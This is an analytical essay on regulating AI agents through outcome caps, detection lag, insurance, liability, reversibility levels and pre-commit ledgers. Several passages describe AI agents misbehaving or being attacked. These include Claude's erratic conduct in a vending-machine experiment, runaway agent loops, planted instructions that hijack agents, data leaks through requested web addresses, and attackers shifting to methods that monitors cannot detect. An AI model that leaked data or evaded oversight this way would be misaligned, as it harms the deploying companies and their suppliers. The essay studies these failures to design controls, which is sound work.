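The minimum changes the deployer's cheapest choice from spending nothing to spending $20,000, which is also best for society. Spending $100,000 would remove the risk of liability but cost the deployer more than either choice. The minimum works even though it is only half the ideal amount. Kolstad and colleagues show more generally that when firms would otherwise take too little care, the best minimum is usually below the ideal level. When firms already take too much care, any effective minimum makes matters worse.

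These results depend on strong assumptions: firms know the minimum, the regulator enforces it with certainty, courts never accept less, and firms do not otherwise change their view of what courts will do. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how firms revise their expectations.

Their argument applies to a general duty to supervise agents with reasonable care. Because agents are new, deployers are probably very unsure what a court would require, and a modest legal minimum could help. The argument doesn't apply to a $100,000 cap, because the deployer knows where liability begins. Shavell's reasons for using both do apply to such a cap, since some deployers cannot pay the fine and regulators will miss some breaches. If fines for exceeding the cap already restrain most deployers, a legislature can set the accompanying daily ceiling higher than it would if the ceiling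 were the only limit.

### Minimum assets

To keep out companies that couldn't pay the fine, the legislature could let only those with enough assets use certain agents. In the case of the $50,000 gain, a company able to pay a $250,000 fine would expect to pay 0.2 × $250,000 = $50,000, which just cancels the gain. The legislature could therefore require deployers to have at least $250,000 in assets.

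This would also exclude companies that do more good than harm. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, causes only about $100,000 on average. Requiring owners to have $2 million would keep out some who could easily pay for the average harm. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best minimum is therefore below the largest possible harm.

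A company could also meet the requirement when it registers, then move the money elsewhere before a regulator fines it. To prevent this, the law would have to require the company to keep the money available, for instance as a deposit.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory liability insurance lets a company with few assets operate if it pays for the risk it creates. Shavell describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay $1,000 on average. With $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, much closer to the average harm of $10,000.

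Insurance can encourage precautions if the insurer can observe them. Cutting the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points would then lower this person's premium by $500, whereas without insurance the same precaution would be worth only $100 to them. If the insurer cannot observe precautions, insurance can make people less careful.

Another of Shavell's examples, converted into dollars, shows how. A deployer has $50,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm. Precautions costing $2,490 would reduce the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. They cut the deployer's expected loss by 5% × $50,000 = $2,500, so it takes them. Now suppose the law requires $87,000 in assets and insurance combined. After paying the premium, the deployer has less than $46,000 left to lose. The precautions now cut its expected loss by less than $2,300, so it stops taking them. A minimum-assets rule would not have this effect.

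An insurer can verify that a payment account has a spending limit or that an agent has no access to the contract-signing tool, but it will find it harder to tell how carefully employees read the orders they approve. Insurers may therefore prefer to make cover conditional on input limits, even if the law only caps outcomes.

Insurance works better for damages than for fines. Shavell notes that people cannot buy liability insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. If exceeding a cap carried one of these penalties, compulsory insurance would do nothing to deter the company that gains $50,000 from a breach.

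### Liability for several firms

A legislature can also make other companies in the supply chain liable, such as the one that supplied the agent. Suppose the fine is $300,000 and the supplier has to pay whatever the deployer cannot. The deployer still expects to lose only $20,000, but the supplier expects to pay 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 if the deployer breaches the cap. The supplier therefore has a reason to build in a spending limit, charge risky customers more or refuse to serve them.

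According to Shavell, holding an additional party liable improves care most reliably when that party can observe what the first party does. A supplier that runs the agent on its own servers may see every order. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot see the orders or withdraw the model from a careless user. Making that developer liable could discourage publication without making deployers more careful. Companies may also respond by keeping less money in the part of the business that could be liable.

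### The case for waiting until harm occurs

Galle argues that regulators should charge companies in advance more often, partly because companies cannot always pay afterwards. Logue illustrates the problem with a product that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, an average of $100 per unit. A company with only $2 million treats its later liability as a cost of $20 per unit, but a tax of $100 on each sale would make it face the full cost.

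Logue replies that courts and regulators have better information when they act after harm has occurred, because they can measure the harm instead of predicting it. If a regulator acting in advance knows only the industry average, a single tax charges safe products too much and dangerous ones too little. Galle proposed sorting companies into a few groups by risk and charging each group a different rate. Logue points out that insurers already do this, and have better data on accidents and a financial reason to set accurate prices. Compulsory insurance would turn a possible later penalty into a premium that companies pay in advance.

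He thinks waiting until after a breach to impose penalties works best when companies are solvent and well informed or have full insurance. It is poorly suited to harms that no payment can repair.

Insurers do not always make their customers safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives examples of insurers funding safety research and enforcing safety codes, but also of insurers charging too little to win customers or encouraging box-ticking. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects insurance to improve safety most for rare catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers. He proposes requiring the few companies that develop the most advanced models to insure against such risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone.

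Trout sees much less potential in insurance for small risks and for accidents that harm a company's own customers, where market pressure already encourages some care. His argument therefore gives little support to compulsory insurance for every firm with an AI purchasing agent. Compulsory insurance would also let insurers decide which firms may use an agent. Logue notes that most American states have arrangements to cover drivers whom ordinary insurers reject, so that an insurer's refusal does not amount to a driving ban. A legislature that required insurance for agents would have to decide whether to offer deployers the same protection.

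## The delay between a breach and its detection

A fine or a higher insurance premium follows a breach only after somebody has found it, and until then the agent can keep making the breach worse. The detection lag is the time from a breach until someone who can stop the agent learns of it and acts. A longer lag means a greater overshoot, which is how far the agent exceeds its cap before it stops.

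### The parts of the lag

After the purchasing agent passes its $100,000 cap on open commitments, five things have to happen:

1. A system records the order that took the total past the cap.
2. Software combines that order with the company's other orders, payments and cancellations.
3. A person or a program notices that the total is too high.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so.
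5. The agent stops, along with any scripts and sub-agents it has started.

An hour's delay in any of these steps adds an hour to the lag, but the remedies differ. Faster accounting software shortens the second step, but it doesn't help if nobody reads the alert all weekend.

The last step can fail even when the others work. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets customers set a budget that shuts down rented machines when costs reach a threshold. But if a machine belongs to a group that AWS automatically keeps at a certain size, AWS restarts or replaces it. To prevent this, the customer must also remove the permissions the group uses to launch machines.

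Developers seem to describe monitoring records much more often than ways to stop an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public research papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six clearly showed at what point a person or a policy could stop the agent. The sample favours technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

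### Overshoot equals pace times lag

If an agent adds to its total at a steady pace *r* and the detection lag is *L*, then

overshoot = *r* × *L*.

In the purchasing example, the supervisor receives records six hours late. Suppose the supervisor watches them constantly and can stop the agent at once, so the lag is exactly six hours. Suppose also that the agent works the whole time with no daily ceiling, and that the company makes no payments during that time.

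- At the normal pace of $5,000 an hour, the agent overshoots by $30,000 and ends at $130,000.
- At full speed, $50,000 an hour, it overshoots by $300,000 and ends at $400,000.

At full speed, the agent passes the cap after two hours, before the supervisor has seen its first order. By the time that order appears in the records, the agent has committed $300,000.

If several agents share a cap, their paces add up, so ten agents at the normal pace overshoot as far as one at full speed. If an agent stops work at 5 p.m., the records can catch up before morning, but an agent that works all night keeps acting for the whole lag.

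The formula does not work for a single large action. If an agent with no open commitments signs a $180,000 supply agreement, it exceeds the cap by $80,000 in one step, however quickly the supervisor reacts.

### Shortening the lag or slowing the agent

Halving the lag and halving the agent's pace reduce the overshoot equally. Suppose a legislature is willing to tolerate an overshoot of $10,000. The company could meet this requirement in any of three ways:

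| Agent's pace | Longest permissible lag |
|---|---|
| $50,000 an hour | 12 minutes |
| $5,000 an hour | 2 hours |
| $1,667 an hour | 6 hours |

However, at $1,667 an hour, the agent would order only about $13,300 of parts in an eight-hour day, a third of what the factory needs. The factory would face this shortage every day, even when it had no unpaid orders and was in no danger of exceeding the cap.

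A shorter lag requires more frequent checks. In September 2025 the data company Snowflake began letting customers update their budgets every hour, but its *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) warns that this increases the computing cost of the budget itself. Human supervision is more expensive. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost $525,600 at $60 an hour.

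Software can react faster and more cheaply than a person, but it may act on incomplete records. If it has counted a $20,000 order but not yet its cancellation, it may stop an agent that is still below the cap. An automatic stop can also affect more than the agent. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to cut off a project that exceeds its budget, but doing so stops every Google Cloud service in the project, including the company's website if it runs there.

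If the monitoring system breaks down, the lag has no upper limit. A slow agent will still pass the cap eventually, but people have longer to find the fault. If the control on the agent's speed breaks down, a short lag limits the damage. A company with a lot to lose therefore has a reason to use both monitoring and a speed control.

### Why inputs are usually quicker to measure

A system that supplies an input can often count it at the same time. For example, a bank can check an account's balance before releasing money. An outcome such as open commitments takes longer to add up because it often depends on records from several organisations.

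There are exceptions in both directions. A database can log each changed record immediately, so the number of changes may be available before the bill for the computing that made them. The number of tokens a model has used is available only after a call ends, although Ye and Tan report that some providers now give running totals while the model is still writing. They also report that developers still have no way to interrupt the model partway and keep what it has written.

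Spending on cloud computing is an input that companies often measure slowly. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets for Azure, its cloud service, says that cost data typically arrives after 8–24 hours. Azure compares the data with the budget every 24 hours and normally sends an email within an hour of finding that costs have reached a threshold. If each step took the longest time given here, the email would arrive 49 hours after the spending. The email does not stop the spending, so someone still has to read it and act.

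AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before it notifies the customer. It sends an alert about actual costs only once in each budget period, so a customer who misses that email on the third of the month will not get another until the next period.

AI services can react faster. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, March 2026) announced monthly spending caps for projects that use Google's Gemini models. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, these caps take effect after about ten minutes, and users must pay for anything they spend in that time.

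PPC Land also mentions a developer who reported that charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes, or $600 an hour, even after the developer had deleted every key that gave access to the service. At that pace, the delays would have the following consequences:

| Service | Delay | Spending during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini spending caps | About 10 minutes | About $100 |
| AWS budgets | 8–12 hours between updates | $4,800–7,200 |
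| Azure budget alerts | 8–49 hours | $4,800–29,400 |

The developer's report also shows that late bills can make it unclear whether a stop has worked. Until all the charges have arrived, the customer cannot tell whether the extra $200 came from new activity or from earlier activity that Google had only just billed.

Even a prepaid account may not be a firm limit if the provider records spending late. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that an automated agent ran up that debt while the company's billing system was behind. Nobody appears to have confirmed the report. OpenAI's *Spend limits* acknowledges that the company does not enforce its hard limits instantly, but says that spending can exceed them "slightly". A law that relied on prepaid accounts would need to require the provider either to refuse payments beyond the balance or to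 cover the excess.

The lag can also grow without warning. *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery* (Cerrato, 2026) reproduces a notice in which Google warned that, because of a fault in the system that sends customers their billing data, costs from 10 January 2026 onwards might be missing. A company that relied on this data to stop its agents could have seen the lag grow from hours to an unknown length from one day to the next.

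### The loop that cost $47,000

A breach can last a long time when nobody is watching. Ye and Tan cite the case of two agents that got stuck in a loop and ran up a $47,000 bill, based on an account by Teja Kusireddy that the news site TechStartups carried on 14 November 2025.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a company called GetOnStack that used four agents to research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and they continued like this for eleven days. The company had no limit on the number of exchanges and no live monitoring of costs.

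The weekly costs that ZenML reports do not add up to $47,000. They were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, when the team stopped the agents. These add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 unexplained. GetOnStack was also developing a product to prevent such failures, so it had a commercial reason to tell a dramatic story. The case is better evidence that a loop can go unnoticed for days than of how much such a loop costs.

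If the weekly figures are right, the delay probably came mostly from the company being slow to notice the rising costs, rather than from slow billing. Costs in the second week were already seven times those in the first, so somebody who compared the two could have investigated after the company had spent $1,018. A simple alert for any week that cost more than twice the previous one could have shortened the delay.

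### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some AI laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The main duties of these providers under the Act do not apply yet.

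An agent can take many actions within these periods. The table shows how much the purchasing agent could order if it ran continuously and nobody stopped it before the deadline.

| Deadline | At $5,000 an hour | At $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2 days | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| 72 hours | $360,000 | $3.6 million |
| 10 days | $1.2 million | $12 million |
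| 15 days | $1.8 million | $18 million |

A company can stop its agent before the reporting deadline. The deadline limits how long the company can take to tell the regulator, and it starts to run only once the company knows about the incident. If a company discovered a reportable incident after eleven days, a 72-hour deadline would let it report as late as day 14, and a 15-day deadline as late as day 26.

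Most breaches of a cap would not be reportable under these laws. The American duties fall on developers of advanced models, not on a manufacturer that uses an agent to buy parts. California's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, but an order for too many parts would not qualify. A legislature that capped agents' holdings would have to write a separate reporting duty for deployers.

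Such a duty would rarely help the first company affected, but it could protect others. Suppose a faulty update makes a purchasing agent exceed its cap by $30,000 at each of 200 companies. If the first company's report leads to a warning that reaches 150 of the others in time, the warning prevents $4.5 million of excess orders. Reports also give regulators evidence for penalties. If they stated when each of the five steps took place, regulators could also see where companies lose the most time.

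### From periodic to continuous oversight

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or to intervene when necessary. They say the EU's AI Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. But an agent's behaviour can change during a single task. Partway through Anthropic's vending-machine experiment, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. An inspector who had examined only the first few days might have concluded that Claude was running the shop competently.

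If a regulator inspects at fixed intervals and nobody else is watching, a breach lasts half an interval on average before the regulator finds it, and a whole interval at worst. With quarterly inspections and 250 working days a year, the purchasing agent could place $2.5 million of orders at its normal pace between inspections.

A regulator can inspect periodically if somebody else measures continuously. The Indian emissions market described earlier combined continuous measurement with a settlement every few weeks. That arrangement suits agents less well. A purchasing agent can suddenly work ten times as fast, and a fine several weeks later will not stop it, so somebody has to be able to act on the measurements immediately.

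Continuous monitoring of a cap would require:

- an up-to-date record of the total for all the deployer's agents, in a format that other organisations' software can read
- a person or program with the authority to stop the agents at any hour
- a quick way to restart them after a false alarm
- protection for the commercial secrets in the record, such as the prices a company pays its suppliers.

Doing this for every deployer would be expensive for a regulator. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents. They also warn that the EU could be slow to intervene because it splits enforcement between national authorities and the European AI Office.

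A legislature could instead require deployers to monitor their own agents and have the regulator test how quickly the deployers react. An inspector could add fictitious orders to a copy of a company's records until the total passed the cap, then time how long the company took to stop a test agent. If the company took six hours and the limit was two, it would fail the test, and the regulator would know this before a real agent had exceeded its cap.

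## Effects that cannot be undone

An irreversible effect is a change that no later action can undo at acceptable cost. Shortening the detection lag limits harm that builds up gradually or that the company can repair, but it cannot help once an irreversible effect has occurred. For example, a company that stops its agent within two minutes still cannot take back an email the agent sent in the first minute.

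### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions can be undone exactly, as when an agent deletes a file it created. Compensable actions cannot be undone exactly, but a further action can leave things in an acceptable state, as when an agent cancels a booking for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as a payment that has settled or the deletion of unique data without a backup, can be neither undone nor compensated for.

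Whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances. Deleting a supplier's record is reversible only if the company has kept a copy. A bank may be able to stop a payment, but only until it settles.

Disclosure is harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues treat a mistaken email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. A correction works if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but if the purchasing agent sends the company's price list to a competitor, the competitor will still know the prices after a correction.

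An action can also be legally irreversible even if it is technically easy to reverse. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests agents on business tasks, including one that requires a change advisory board's approval before the agent alters an IT system. An agent that skips this step can restore the old setting, but it cannot obtain prior approval after the fact. A legislature that requires approval must therefore decide whether a deployer that restores everything has still broken the law.

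### Five levels of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most detailed classification. It assigns levels to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools.

| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
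| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

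An action qualifies as R1 only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of every edit may meet only the first condition. The software treats any action it does not recognise as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of these recoveries work. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight tests that included such edits. A more careful method removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's work when the two had edited different paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged. These results suggest that a reversible change can become harder to undo if it goes undetected for a long time, because people keep working on top of it.

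The levels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept their original level, 67 moved to a higher one and six moved to a lower one. The 21.5% therefore reflects draft judgments about tools, and a stricter reviewer would probably raise it.

Developers' own labels would be a weak basis for a law. The protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into levels, the result differed from their own list for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 of those tools, relying on the label would have removed an approval that the list required.

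### Testing a guard on recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi used the levels to build a guard, a program that asks for approval before any action at R2 or above. The guard also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 949 of these runs, somebody had planted instructions to trick the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They compared the guard with a test that only distinguishes reading from writing and one that asks only about high-severity actions.

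| | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no interruption, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity test | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write test | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The guard paused 11 more harmful actions than the read/write test and added only nine approvals to the harmless runs. All 11 involved fetching a web page. This looks like reading, but an agent can leak data by putting it in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard paused only 18 harmful actions. The improvement therefore came from recognising one way of leaking data, and is little evidence about whether five levels work better than two.

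The replay does not show how much harm the guard would prevent, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they have not shown a reduction in real-world harm. Nobody answered the requests for approval, and a person might have approved the harmful actions. The comparison also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that they could not trace to one action, and it covers only one model.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

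Agents seem to use irreversible tools much less often than those tools' share of the list would suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. Cosmic, a software company, reports that 0.8% of actions in this research appeared irreversible, that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a page of research notes, gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

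A share of 0.8% means that one action in 125 is irreversible. If these actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, since an agent that answers customers sends far more emails than one that edits code. If people supervised irreversible actions as often as other actions, about one action in 460 would be both irreversible and unsupervised. The real share could be much lower if companies supervise irreversible actions more closely.

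The British government's AI Security Institute studied 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of tools that change something outside the agent, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65%. It also found that the number of tool servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where payments can be impossible to reverse.

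### The argument that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that detection cannot lower the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. Both are economists at the Federal Reserve, though they write for themselves and not for the institution. Their argument has five steps:

1. A bank can survive ordinary losses by holding capital, because new money replaces lost money. No reserve can make leaked data secret again.
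2. A company has three ways to control an agent. It can review what the agent does, arrange to undo mistakes, or take away the agent's ability to do certain things.
3. Undoing mistakes does not help when the effect is irreversible.
4. Review does not help either if it cannot stop the action before it takes effect.
5. The probability of a catastrophe therefore depends only on what the agent is able to do, and the company can reduce it only by taking abilities away.

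In one version of the model, catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of Λ per year. The chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*).

If Λ is 0.1, the chance of a catastrophe within one year is 9.5%. The formula does not include the number, speed or accuracy of monitors, so improving them does not change this chance. If the company removes half of the agent's opportunities to cause a catastrophe, Λ falls to 0.05 and the chance falls to 4.9%.

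In another version, the question is whether a company can keep its worst losses within a limit. In the numerical example, each customer session has a 0.59% chance of a catastrophe, which costs at least $50,000. The company wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. But catastrophes make up 59% of those sessions, so the average is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or $29,500. Spending more on review or backups cannot bring it down to $2,500.

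Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from real agents. The structure of the argument matters more than the numbers, and the argument depends heavily on its fourth step.

### If review can stop the action in time

Nagaraj and Lee state that their result depends on review failing to intercept the irreversible action. If review blocks a catastrophe with probability *q*, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − *q*. In the example, blocking 90% of catastrophes would reduce it from nearly $30,000 to nearly $3,000, which is still too high. Blocking 92% would bring it below $2,500.

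That calculation uses the smallest possible catastrophe. Catastrophes in the simulation are usually larger, and the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is about $148,000. Review would then have to block about 98% of catastrophes, assuming it catches large and small ones equally often. That is demanding but not impossible for an employee who approves dozens of requests a day.

A delay before an action becomes final has a similar effect. A monitor that reacts within an hour can stop a payment that settles after a day, but no monitor can stop one that settles at once. Nagaraj and Lee count settlement delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because they change what the agent can do alone. Their claim that only prevention works therefore still allows for a person to approve each payment before it goes out.

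The model also leaves out warning signs. A hijacked agent may spend an hour searching through files before it sends anything. A monitor that noticed the search and stopped the agent would prevent the disclosure. Nagaraj and Lee rule this out by assuming that nothing the monitor does while the agent runs affects how often catastrophes occur.

Detection can also reduce the number of irreversible acts after the first one. If an agent is emailing 10,000 customers' medical records one at a time, stopping it after 50 protects the other 9,950 customers. The formula does not include this benefit because it gives the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is the same whether the agent is stopped after 50 emails or sends them all.

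The nonprofit Partnership on AI starts from a similar point but makes a different practical recommendation. It holds that reliable real-time controls are more necessary when outcomes are irreversible, as with financial transfers and deleted records, and that companies should use several layers of controls because no single one catches everything. The two positions are compatible if the controls act before the transfer or deletion is final, but an alert even a minute afterwards would be too late under either.

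### How detection can redirect attackers

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that better detection can make irreversible harm more likely when someone is attacking the agent. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a method that the company can detect and an undetectable one that leads to the irreversible harm. As the company spends more on detection, the attacker gains less from the detectable method and moves effort to the undetectable one.

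In the paper's example, the attacker initially puts 14% of its effort into the undetectable method. After a large increase in spending on detection, that share rises to 99.8%, and the harm from that method rises from 0.15 to 0.40 units.

But the same figures imply that total harm falls from 1.08 units to 0.40, because the detectable method causes about 0.93 units at first and almost none at the end. Detection makes matters worse overall only if a unit of irreversible harm is at least 3.7 times as bad as a unit of reversible harm. That may be true of a leaked list of passwords, but probably not of an unwanted order.

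The result also depends on the attacker always using all its effort. A real attacker might give up or choose another company when the easy method stops working. The model does not cover accidents, since an agent that deletes a database by mistake is not trying to avoid detection.

### Which legal limits can reach an irreversible act

Suppose the purchasing agent can send emails and has access to a file with the bank details of 2,000 suppliers. One day it sends the file to the wrong address.

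If a company's AI agent discloses 2,000 supplier records in one step, a cap of 100 disclosed records would not stop it when the regulator checks the total afterwards. The prospect of a fine may persuade the company to restrict the agent beforehand, but then the restriction protects the suppliers, rather than the cap.

Spending ceilings and time limits fail too, because a budget restrains an agent only when causing more harm uses more of the resource. The email costs almost nothing and takes a few seconds to send, and a token budget small enough to prevent one short email would also prevent any useful work.

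The law can guard against this act by denying the agent the tool or the file, or by requiring a person to approve the email before it is sent. An outcome cap could do so only if software checked a shared record of irreversible exposure before each act.

An agent without a delete tool may still be able to delete records by running a database command, and one without a contract-signing tool might accept a supplier's terms by email. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a command that begins like a simple query can change data, because it may call other functions. A law should therefore name the effect that the deployer must prevent, such as permanent deletion of customer records, and leave the deployer to find every tool that could cause it.

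A legislature can also require deployers to make the act reversible. Zhai and colleagues argue that better tools can remove the loss from an irreversible step, which no improvement in an agent's planning can do. A company could keep deleted records for 30 days or hold outgoing emails for a set time. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a problem. If the supervisor's records arrive six hours late, holding emails for eight hours gives the supervisor up to two hours to act.

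Nagaraj and Lee give a reason to make such measures compulsory. When one company's agent can spread harm to others, each company has an incentive to prevent only the harm that comes back to it. In their simulation of 200 connected companies, requiring the level of prevention that was best for the whole group reduced expected harm by 39%. The companies and their connections are invented, so the figure shows only that the reduction could be large. The argument applies mainly to harm that spreads, such as stolen credentials, and less to harm a company does to itself, such as deleting its own records.

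### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a general argument for caution about irreversible acts. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development cannot be undone and nobody yet knows how valuable the area will be if left alone. Preserving it for now keeps both options open. They showed that the chance to learn more adds to the value of waiting, even for a decision-maker who cares only about average results. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

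Suppose an agent proposes deleting old supplier records to save the company $10,000 in storage costs. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the records in a lawsuit, and not having them would then cost it $80,000. Deleting them now gains $10,000 − $8,000 = $2,000 on average, so it looks better than keeping them forever.

Now suppose the company will know within a year whether there will be a lawsuit. Storing the records until then costs $1,000, which leaves $9,000 to save. The company then deletes the records and saves the $9,000 if there is no lawsuit, and keeps them if there is one. Waiting therefore gains 0.9 × $9,000 = $8,100 on average, four times as much as deleting them now. Waiting is better only because of what the company learns during the year. If it would learn nothing, waiting would cost it $1,000.

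This argument does not justify banning every irreversible act. If storage cost $8,000 for the year, waiting would gain only 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800, and the company should delete the records at once. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. An agent that discovers a dangerous fault in a part should warn customers immediately, even though nobody can take the warning back, because a day's delay could lead to an injury.

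Blanket precaution would also interrupt much harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi's guard triggered an average of 1.57 approval requests per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without interruption. At ten minutes per approval and $60 an hour, as in the earlier example, approvals for the average harmless run would cost about $16 in employee time.

A legislature could limit this cost by considering the size of the possible harm as well as whether anyone can undo it. At the same wage, one approval costs $10. If one email in 1,000 contains a serious mistake and the reviewer catches half of them, approval is worth its cost only when a mistake would do more than $20,000 of harm. A mistake in a routine order confirmation would rarely do that much harm, but a mistake in an email with 2,000 suppliers' bank details probably would. The law could let the agent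 write freely to suppliers on an approved list and require approval for new recipients or attachments containing personal data.

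## Checking an outcome cap before each action takes effect

A person who approves emails and payments one at a time cannot easily see what they add up to. A pre-commit check solves this by testing each action against the running total before it takes effect. The purchasing agent then cannot exceed the $100,000 cap, however fast it works, because the check refuses any order that would push the total over the cap and does not rely on a person to notice.

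When several agents share a cap, the software has to reserve room under it for each order before checking the next. Suppose a company already has $95,000 of open commitments and two of its agents each propose a $4,000 order at the same moment. If the software only reads the current total, it calculates a new total of $99,000 for each order, finds that this is below the cap and approves both. The actual total is then $103,000, which exceeds the cap.

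Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a ledger that does this for a fleet, meaning several agents working for the same deployer. Their budget is an outcome cap despite its name, because it counts the losses actions leave behind, not the resources agents use.

### How the ledger works

A program outside the agents handles each proposed action in four steps:

1. It estimates the loss that would remain after every available refund, cancellation or repair. This estimate is the action's charge.
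2. It looks up the accounts of the agent, the workflow the agent belongs to and the owner. On each account, it adds the new charge to the charges already reserved or confirmed.
3. If any account would go over its limit, it refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves the charge on all the accounts at once.
4. It confirms the charge when the action takes effect, or releases the reservation if somebody cancels or successfully reverses the action.

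Because losses are uncertain, the charge is a cautious estimate. In the paper's example, a purchase loses 25% of its value on average, but the charge is 52%, a figure that the actual loss exceeds only 5% of the time. A $40,000 order therefore has a charge of $20,800. With some invented balances, the check would look like this:

| Account | Limit | Already used | With the new order |
|---|---|---|---|
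| Agent | $50,000 | $10,000 | $30,800 |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $100,000 | $120,800 |
| Company | $250,000 | $235,000 | $255,800 |

The agent and its workflow have room for the order, but the company does not, so the program refuses it.

The program identifies each action from the tool and online service it uses, then uses a list that people have checked to find how much the action counts toward the cap. The agent never supplies this amount. If the program cannot identify the type of action, it applies the highest amount that might fit.

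### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the ledger in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order and had a limit on how often it could order. The company would accept $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is the part of each purchase's value that it could not recover.

Each run lasted 1,000 time steps. In each of 950 steps, each agent had a 1-in-2,000 chance of proposing an order, typically for about $15,000. In each of the other 50, an alert about rising prices raised that chance to 1 in 20. On average, a run produces about 24 orders outside the alert and 125 during it. The results are averages over 300 runs.

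| Control | Exposure as a multiple of the tolerance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limits, 50 agents | 2.4 | $600,000 |
| Individual limits, 1,000 agents | 48 | $12 million |
| Circuit breaker, no delay | 1.03 | $257,500 |
| Circuit breaker, 50-step delay | 2.2 | $550,000 |
| Ledger | 0.48 | $120,000 |

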